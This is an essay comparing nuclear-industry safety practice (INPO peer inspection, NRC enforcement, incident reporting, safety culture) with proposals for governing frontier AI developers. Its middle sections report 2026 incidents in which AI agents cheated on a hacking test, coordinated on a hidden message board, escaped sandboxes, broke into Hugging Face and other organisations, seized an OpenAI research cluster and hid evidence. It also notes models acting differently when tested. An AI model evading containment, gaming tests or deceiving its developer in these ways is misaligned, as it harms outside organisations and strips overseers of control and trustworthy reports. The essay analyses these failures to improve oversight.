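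Even an industry with numerical limits can produce bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites two researchers who found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima accident, while procedures looked correct on paper. Kierans and colleagues therefore want AI developers to record when they decide to trade safety against other goals, and why.

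### Are invented numbers worse than none?

Critics of numerical limits object that a made-up probability looks as authoritative as a measured one. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times and expect the next one to behave similarly, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and nobody has any record of how often superintelligent systems escape. A company could choose optimistic figures, multiply them and announce that it had met the limit. Rasmussen's team had far better data than AI developers have and was still rebuked for overconfidence.

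Part of the answer is to use bounds, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did when they assumed the worst about nitrogen. In testing, if a safeguard passes *n* independent trials without failing, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100 would therefore take about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The bound applies to real use only if the trials resemble it. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently, which can make the results unreliable no matter how many trials the developer runs.

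Where tests are impossible, analysts can ask each expert separately for an estimated range, have the group discuss why they disagree, and then ask again. The NRC has used such panels to estimate how often large cooling pipes break, because so few ever have. In AI the experts disagree far more. Engels and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of losing control over advanced AI at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it negligible. Asking each of them what evidence would change his mind could show which experiments are worth doing, whereas averaging their estimates would hide the disagreement.

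A regulator can also set a precautionary limit without estimating any probability. In 1950 American officials could not calculate how often a reactor would fail, so they kept people away from it, using a rule of thumb that set the distance in miles at 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would have needed about 17 miles on every side. Adding containment buildings later allowed designers to use much shorter distances.

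OpenAI now follows a similar rule and trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. The severity of the possible harm is a good reason to make such limits strict at first. David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, said in The Atlantic that a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown, according to Engadget. If he is right, the frequency of reactor core damage that the NRC accepts would be far too high for such a loss of control.

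## Inspection by peers and enforcement by regulators

Someone outside the company has to check that a plant is as safe as its safety case claims. In the American nuclear power industry, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) both do this. The NRC can fine a company or close its plant, whereas INPO has no legal powers and keeps its findings private. People who want AI companies to copy the nuclear industry usually mean INPO, so it matters how much INPO could achieve without the NRC's enforcement.

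### How INPO works

President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. Before the end of 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and chose Dennis Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first captain of the first nuclear submarine, to run it.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. Each team combines INPO staff with specialists on loan from other operators. Over about two weeks, they watch people at work, question them and see how control-room crews handle accidents in a simulator. They compare the plant with the best practice they have seen elsewhere, not with the legal minimum. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho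 Nieh, calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the rating, but the chief executives of the other nuclear companies do. They meet several times a year, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* reports that attendance is mandatory when they discuss INPO's evaluations. The head of a company with a weak plant has to explain to the others what its problems are and how the company will fix them. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

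A poor rating can also cost an operator money, because the ratings influence what it pays the industry's collective insurance company (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had dealt with specific safety problems.

Confidentiality encourages staff to speak frankly to the inspectors, but it means people living near a plant can't find out how INPO rates it. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

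The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its recovery plan was inadequate, and by early 1988 the company's two most senior executives were leaving. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the government had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day.

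### Why the companies let each other in

In the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues, as Victor does, that Three Mile Island taught nuclear companies that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Well-run companies therefore had a selfish reason to care about badly run ones, even those hundreds of miles away. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which members of an industry develop shared standards of conduct and put pressure on those who fall short. He takes INPO's record as evidence against the common view that companies can't regulate themselves effectively.

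The companies also shared a financial risk. Since 1975, Congress has required every reactor owner to help pay claims from a major accident that exceed the responsible plant's own insurance. The newsletter writer Reddy argues that INPO emerged partly because operators saw that someone else's negligence could cost them money. Fear of losing public support, and with it the whole business, was probably a stronger motive, since the maximum payment was only $5 million per reactor when INPO was founded in 1979. The maximum is now about $158 million per reactor, so a company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion for another company's mistake.

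Peer inspection was easier because the utilities rarely competed for customers. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area and charged prices that state officials approved. An engineer from Michigan could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would help his employer take the plant's customers. This makes INPO a weaker precedent for AI, where companies do compete. However, many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, and INPO survived.

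### What INPO achieved

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors were producing about 60 per cent of the electricity they could have produced at constant full power. By 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years, according to Claims Journal, and utility officials gave INPO much of the credit. Safety and output can improve together because many faults that endanger a reactor also force it to shut down. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

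Khan (1998) tried to isolate INPO's effect in an MIT master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. The thesis connected a new computer model of how information flows through the industry to an existing model of a nuclear utility, to simulate how a company learns from INPO and how its performance changes as a result. Camacho reports that 1998 research at MIT, apparently the same work, found that INPO led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output.

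A simulation can show that an explanation is plausible, but its results depend on the modeller's assumptions. If the modeller assumes that companies make fewer mistakes when they receive more lessons, INPO will appear to help. A stronger test would compare INPO members with similar companies that did not belong, but every American nuclear utility is a member.

NRC rules also became stricter after 1979, and some of the worst plants closed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidated ownership were associated with a 10 per cent rise in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time offline. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, given how much managers say they changed because of it, but nobody has reliably measured its share. Its inspections can also miss serious problems. INPO teams visited the Davis-Besse plant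 during the years when acid was eating into the lid of its reactor vessel.

### Offshore oil gets a weaker version

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Two INPO officials addressed the presidential commission investigating the spill, and the commission became interested in creating a similar body for the oil industry. Its co-chairman William Reilly said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

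Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the commission's staff wanted an organisation that could conduct independent audits and impose sanctions or give rewards. The staff also said that a lobbying group such as the American Petroleum Institute (API) should not run it. The commission's final report in January 2011, quoted by ThinkProgress, called the API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution in the industry". The API wrote many of the industry's technical standards, but the commission believed that the API's lobbying compromised that role, according to Petroleum News.

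The industry nevertheless created its safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety, inside the API in 2011. The center shares lessons from incidents, collects safety data and accredits firms that audit companies' safety management. It began with deepwater drilling, and membership was voluntary. It does not rate companies in front of their rivals' chief executives, and no collective insurer charges companies more for poor results. The government put more pressure on companies by requiring them to have safety management systems and, later, to have accredited outside auditors check them.

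Oil companies had less reason than nuclear utilities to fear that one company's accident would ruin the rest. The government's ban on new deepwater drilling lasted about five months, whereas American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after Three Mile Island. Oil companies also compete to find and develop oilfields, so they have more information to keep from one another. The offshore case suggests that an industry won't create its own INPO after a disaster unless its companies believe another one could put them out of business.

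### Reactor start-ups and the weakening of nuclear rules

INPO now faces a similar difficulty in its own industry. In 2026 the US Department of Energy was running a pilot programme for new types of reactor and aimed to have some of them sustain a chain reaction by 4 July. Camacho found that only one of nine participating companies, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which has support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, said it hoped to join. Three others said they might, and the remaining four did not answer the question.

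Some of the start-ups' caution is reasonable. Many of them have designs but no working reactor, and INPO developed its methods for much larger plants. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said the company wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors before committing to INPO's framework. INPO had still signed up eleven reactor suppliers and was talking to a dozen more companies. But companies that have never run a reactor haven't seen the benefits INPO promises, and a former NRC official told Camacho that they are more likely to see INPO as red tape.

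Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections at existing plants. Nieh justified this partly by saying that the industry's safety culture is extremely robust. That may be true of experienced operators, but Peach Bottom is a warning against treating INPO as a substitute for the NRC. If the NRC steps back because peer inspection works well, peer inspection may become less effective, since the NRC's oversight is part of why it works.

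Heidy Khlaaf and a fellow safety engineer, Sofia Guerra, argue that governments are weakening nuclear safety in order to power AI. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), written for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf point to several changes in the United States:

- An executive order of February 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of rule-making at independent agencies, including the NRC.
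- An order in May gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether a company may build and run a new reactor, even if the design has no safety record.
- The May order also told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and the rule that operators keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.
- Reactors in the pilot programme do not need an NRC licence, and the NRC has agreed that when it later reviews designs approved by the Department of Energy, it will concentrate on new risks.

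AI companies want the extra electricity quickly, and some are investing in the reactor companies that would supply them. Guerra and Khlaaf worry that these customers will put pressure on the plants' safety culture.

The evidence that the NRC has lost some independence is strong, because it is written plainly in the orders. The evidence that AI is the cause is more mixed. One of the May orders mentions a global race to dominate AI, but in 2024 Congress had already told the NRC to license reactors faster, with support from both parties and for several reasons, including climate change. It is also too early to know whether the changes will cause accidents. The immediate lesson for anyone who wants AI companies to imitate nuclear power is that even a long-established safety regulator can lose authority when a government is in a hurry.

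### Proposals for AI

David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, wants the biggest AI companies operating in the United States to set up a consortium that reviews its members' work, and later to admit others. In the Los Angeles Times, he says the consortium should learn about new risks but not impose rules or penalties. Nuclear operators lend their best people to INPO, but he doubts that AI developers would do the same for the consortium, so he would hire engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay.

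Bhardwaj also describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another, and cites an AI system that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia as a sign of what could go wrong. He considers government regulation essential but thinks the companies could act sooner. However, he adds that when one company takes a risk, others may feel they have to follow. Nuclear operators had little reason to copy a careless neighbour, but in AI the rivalry that makes inspection desirable also tempts companies to copy the worst behaviour.

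According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Dario Amodei's embedded evaluators would be outsiders, from organisations such as METR, with employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed a body like those that police parts of the financial industry. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. By July 2026 AI companies and the Trump administration seemed to be moving towards Hassabis's idea, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

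AI developers already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members publish advice on safety practices and have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, but they do not inspect one another.

| Body | Members | Access | Secrecy | Sanctions | Independence |
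|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US nuclear utility | Whole plants and their staff | Ratings stay within the industry | Peer pressure, higher insurance costs | Own staff, but a board of utility executives |
| Victor's consortium | Large developers in the US at first | Expert review of members' work | Would need to protect trade secrets | None; governments would punish | Permanent staff separate from any one company |
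| Embedded evaluators | Each developer chooses | Much like an employee's | Depends on the contract | None of their own | Separate employer, but access depends on the developer |
| FINRA, the model for a finance-style body | Nearly all US brokers, by law | Can demand records and testimony | Publishes its penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | More public than industry members on its board; government approves its rules |
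| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers by 2024 | What members choose to share | Shared information mostly private | None | Members fund and run it |

None of the AI bodies combines INPO's features. The Forum has several of the right members, and embedded evaluators have the right access. An AI version of INPO could have both, with evaluators rating every developer on the same scale and the chief executives seeing one another's results. Victor thinks Amodei's plan lacks the necessary independence. A shared employer for the evaluators would partly fix that, because no single developer could then dismiss them.

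INPO's methods would suit the operation of AI systems better than the invention of new ones. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor separates the risk of inventing something dangerous from the risk of operating it badly, and says that nuclear experience is mainly about operation. Inspectors could fairly easily judge whether a developer controls access to its computers, investigates alarms and keeps proper records. They would find it much harder to judge whether a new training method is safe, because other companies may never have tried it. They would also have to visit more often, because a developer can train several generations of models in the 24 months between INPO visits. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

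### Giving companies a stake in each other's accidents

AI developers don't have to pay for one another's accidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes that they form a mutual insurer, a company owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared research. Because members would lose money if one of them was careless, they would have a reason to inspect one another properly. Dattani works for a firm that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but it copies nuclear power's shared liability for accidents, which proposals for peer review often leave out.

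AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* draws a similar conclusion from car insurance. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have insurance, and the insurers fund an institute that rates car safety. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for crashes, whereas a private verifier hired by an AI developer loses nothing directly if it is too lenient.

Insurers of frontier AI have very few comparable losses to study, unlike car insurers, who can learn from millions of crashes. They could still set conditions for coverage, as nuclear insurers did before anyone had much experience of reactor accidents. But no insurer could pay for the worst disasters that AI researchers fear, and a company has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what would bankrupt it. Insurance is therefore more promising for accidents like a large computer break-in than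 for a permanent loss of control of AI.

### What governments can enforce

Victor told KPBS that nearly all successful self-regulation had a government behind it that was ready to do something worse. His example is American electricity companies, which organised to prevent blackouts after a huge one in the north-east. Their voluntary system did not prevent another in 2003, and Congress then made the system's reliability standards compulsory. Victor worries that the US government currently poses no such threat to AI companies.

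The main American agreement is the voluntary accord that the White House announced in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists four commitments: strong internal controls, a team with the power to apply them, an outside auditor to check both, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Cato welcomes the flexibility and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke these public promises. But each company chooses its own auditor, who doesn't need a government licence.

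A company that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 despite favourable reports from its auditor, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also standardise contracts so that developers could not shop around for lenient auditors.

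Illinois and California have gone further than the accord by passing audit laws. A company can't abandon a legal duty as easily as Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause training, but the size of the penalty still matters. California's 2025 transparency law, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, caps fines at $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for companies that raise tens of billions. State AI laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them.

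The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. These powers also apply to American companies that sell in Europe.

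European law largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale. This gap is serious because roughly 95 per cent of the AI agents that escaped during OpenAI's test in July ran on an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight. The NRC normally has to approve a reactor before it starts up, but no public body in the United States or Europe has the same power over the training of a frontier model.

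### Capture, competition law, secrets and China

Critics of self-regulation fear capture, where an inspector comes to serve the companies it inspects. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants measures to make AI laboratories decide in the public interest. INPO's board consists entirely of nuclear executives, so the critics' concern is reasonable. Defenders reply that executives can be harsh judges when a colleague's mistake might ruin them, and that outsiders may not know what to look for. Both points support pairing a peer body with a regulator that can see the peer body's findings, but not relying on the peer body alone.

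Antitrust law is a greater obstacle to AI companies slowing down together than to their inspecting one another. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to pace AI development as competitors restricting output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Sharing safety lessons is less risky, but inspectors who could punish a company might use that power against a rival. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1982, a manufacturer's executive had used his position at an engineering society to have a competitor's boiler safety device declared unsafe, and the court held the society liable. An AI inspectorate would therefore need independent staff, a right of appeal and probably explicit permission from Congress.

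Trade secrets are a harder problem for AI than they were for nuclear power. A good maintenance routine was useful to every utility and gave none much of an advantage, but a better training method may be a developer's most valuable property. Inspectors from rival companies would therefore be unacceptable for much of the work. Permanent inspectors could avoid some of this difficulty, and they could examine alarms, access records and safety decisions without copying the training method. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict conditions, as Brundage and colleagues point out. But the secret method may also be the source of the danger, so the most useful inspections would still require the most trust.

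An American body would leave out Chinese developers, which might then gain ground. Victor accepts this as a starting point because a few companies control most of the frontier market, and he thinks a small group is easier to organise. The nuclear industry offers a precedent for expanding later. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges visits between plants around the world. INPO works with it, and Place told Camacho that INPO had helped bring a next-generation reactor into operation in China. But many American and Chinese officials think AI could decide which country dominates, whereas neither side expected to win the Cold War by running its power stations better. Chinese companies might share lessons about accidents long before they let American inspectors see how they train their models.

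## Whether nuclear safety culture can work in AI companies

Peer inspectors and regulators see only part of what a company does. The rest of the time, safety depends on how its own staff respond when they notice something odd, which nuclear operators try to influence through safety culture. The argument that AI companies could do the same has four premises:

1. Frontier AI can cause severe harm.
2. Failures of organisation contribute to that harm.
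3. The practices of well-run nuclear power stations reduce such failures.
4. Those practices do not depend on the physics of reactors.

If all four are true, AI companies could make their work safer by adopting the practices.

### How much harm the argument requires

Sceptics mostly attack the first premise. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any sacrifice seems acceptable once a risk calculation includes human extinction, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. That is a good objection to expensive policies based on a forecast of extinction. But most nuclear safety practices cost far less than a halt to AI development, so a moderate chance of serious accidents would be enough to justify them.

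The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into organisations that had no part in their tests, support this weaker version of the premise. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, which the site Minval Politika republished in Russian, these incidents have not yet caused large-scale damage. They were closer to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 than to a meltdown.

### The Hugging Face incident

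The best-documented evidence for the second premise is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's test of how well several models could attack computer systems. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards and relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, to contain them. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents worked together on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

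The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed messages and internet access in late May |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident |
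| 8 July | Got out again | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and went public |
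| 26 August | | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports |

The team's discovery in late May was a near miss. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Staff repaired the service and carried on testing, much as workers at Davis-Besse kept replacing clogged filters without finding out where the rust came from. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

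At an American nuclear power station, any worker can enter a problem in a central tracking system, and managers regularly review new entries. A plant may log thousands of problems a year, most of them minor. If OpenAI had used such a system well, the people who opened the incident on 5 July could have found the observation from May.

Staff may also have become used to models escaping. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites an anonymous OpenAI employee who told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of habituation the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after hot gas leaked through a rubber seal. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, which NASA took as evidence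 that the damage was tolerable. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer, recalls that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 while engineers put it at 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

The record on stop authority is mixed. Staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, before they had connected the agents to Hugging Face. But the company had resumed testing after the outage before it understood how its agents had been communicating. A conservative operator would have required an explanation first. The episode doesn't show whether an engineer could have stopped the tests in May.

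The test was also badly designed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Someone who had asked beforehand what could go wrong might have removed the unsolved tasks or given the agents an acceptable way to stop.

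### What other companies could learn from it

Executives at other AI companies soon wanted more details, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

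In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised to share more details after its investigation. A week later it added that agents had also used four accounts on other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the service owners. It published its technical report 36 days after the first statement. By comparison, Babcock & Wilcox had still not sent new instructions to other plants 18 months after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse. OpenAI shared lessons fairly well once it knew what had happened, but other companies had to rely on its willingness to share them.

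The outside investigation was less satisfactory. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI let in three researchers from two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and spent six days there. OpenAI also limited them to the week of the attack, although the episode lasted about two months. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, thinks the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

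Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team did not learn major facts about how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and used AI models to help, but METR's chief scientist found that those models accepted the agents' reasoning too readily. The team's 91-page report was still more detailed than OpenAI's, so even limited access was valuable. But an investigator who needs the company's permission to return is in a much weaker position than a nuclear inspector.

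OpenAI responded by withdrawing the internal model that had led the attack, delaying some training, isolating its tests more strictly and monitoring agents' reasoning more closely. These changes address the technical causes, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether a worried employee's observation would now reach the right manager.

### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April. The public learned of some of the problems about three months after they occurred, though the delay might reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both. Anthropic later used its power to stop work, halting outside cybersecurity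 tests and pausing some riskier training. Its announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which may have prompted Anthropic to look harder at its own tests. If so, OpenAI's openness helped Anthropic find its mistakes, but more by chance than through any regular system.

Homeland Security News Wire reports that news emerged on 23 September that an OpenAI model had broken into the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A proper incident report would give the date OpenAI's staff noticed the break-in and the date they told the Australian authorities. Without those two dates, readers can't judge whether OpenAI reported it promptly. The report would also cover who investigated and what changed. Knowing which precaution failed is much more useful to other developers than knowing that a break-in happened.

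These cases support the second premise, most clearly the two involving Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests. People set up tests badly, and one team's warning did not reach others who needed it. David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, attributes such mistakes to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. Better organisation could have limited the consequences of the models' tendency to cheat, though it would not have removed the tendency itself.

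### Speaking up

In May 2024 Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. OpenAI apologised, dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the agreement, was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in June, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

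The letter asked companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism of risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body
- support open criticism
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last request was the most controversial, because companies have legitimate secrets and employees may misjudge what is safe to reveal. Nuclear workers have a less drastic option. They can take a safety concern directly to the NRC, and federal law protects them from retaliation.

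California's transparency law for frontier AI, SB 53, has offered something similar since January 2026. It protects employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something strange while repairing a server may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

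The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the nuclear idea of safety culture. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists possible signs of one: leaders explain the company's safety framework, staff can challenge decisions, pay and promotion do not encourage excessive risk-taking, and staff report in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Under the code, companies should also tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against those who give authorities information about serious risks.

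A nuclear manager would recognise most of this list. But INPO sends people to watch how staff behave, while AI developers mainly describe their own culture to the European Commission.

### What companies must report

Both regimes also contain duties to report incidents, which can be compared with those of American nuclear power stations.

| Rules | Events covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NRC rules for reactors | Emergencies, and many lesser events such as unplanned shutdowns | One hour for emergencies; usually four or eight hours for lesser events |
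| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from loss of control or stolen weights; catastrophic harm; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| European code of practice | Serious incidents involving a signatory's model | Two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

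Reactor operators have to report many events that hurt nobody. California's law mostly requires reports only after injury, death or catastrophe, so it would not cover many near misses. The attack on Hugging Face injured no one. It might count as deception, because agents hid evidence of what they had done. But the behaviour would also need to have shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe, in a test that was not designed to provoke it, and lawyers could dispute both conditions.

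The 15-day deadline also depends on what counts as discovering a reportable incident. It fell in June if OpenAI discovered the incident when its team noticed internet access in late May, but on 4 August if discovery means making the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. The second reading would give a company with poor internal communication more time to report, unless the law treats what any employee knows as known to the company.

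Congressman Suhas Subramanyam, quoted in The Indian Express, says that reporting such incidents is still voluntary and should become mandatory. He is right that there is no general federal duty to report them, but he overlooks the Californian one. Aviation has a useful model for reporting near misses. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends this kind of protected reporting for AI, so that people can raise hazards safely and their reports have consequences for the organisation.

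### Independent ratings of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates companies on their safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire. Eight outside experts then graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling much more powerful AI.

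| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company scored above a D for its plans to control much more powerful AI. The institute had organised the 2023 pause letter, so it was hardly neutral about the industry, but the outside experts assigned the grades. SaferAI, a French non-profit, reached a similar conclusion by comparing companies' published policies with risk management in established industries. Its highest score in July 2025 was Anthropic's 35 per cent.

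Both ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose. A company with good habits could receive a low grade because it is secretive, and a company could do well by writing excellent policies that it ignores. The two companies at the top of the index were responsible for the best-known incidents of the following summer, which shows that a C+ for published practices is little evidence of how staff will handle a warning. The incidents do not show that these companies were the least careful, because they also had some of the most capable models and disclosed what had happened.

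### Evidence from submarines

The third premise has moderate support in nuclear power, where plants with better survey scores had somewhat fewer problems. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme provides further evidence. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy introduced strict checks on everything that keeps water out of a submarine. *Reflections on safety* describes how it also taught staff a questioning attitude and critical self-evaluation. No submarine certified under the programme has sunk. *Scorpion* was lost in 1968, but the Navy had not fully certified it because it wanted the submarine back in service quickly.

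Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. Better designs account for some of the improvement since then, and SUBSAFE's detailed records of materials and welds may have mattered as much as attitudes. Still, the programme is good evidence for the fourth premise, because it protects hulls using many of the habits that nuclear operators use to protect reactors.

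### Routines without feedback

The policy researcher David Manheim argued in 2023 that AI lacks much of what sustains a safety culture. People in safer industries mostly agree on the dangers and practise dealing with them through checklists and drills. People also pay more attention to a hazard if they are regularly exposed to it or would suffer from a failure themselves. Many AI risks are rare, lie in the future and fall on other people, so routines give staff little practice in managing them. AI companies have also taken their habits from universities, where few researchers think about harm from their own work, and from start-ups that value speed.

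The first part of this argument is weaker than it was in 2023, because agents now escape from tests often enough for companies to practise detecting, stopping and reporting an escape. Nuclear operators rarely experience a serious accident either, and they rehearse for one in simulators. But Manheim's point about who suffers still holds. An operator who works a few metres from a reactor has a personal reason to care about a leak, whereas the July attack mainly harmed another company.

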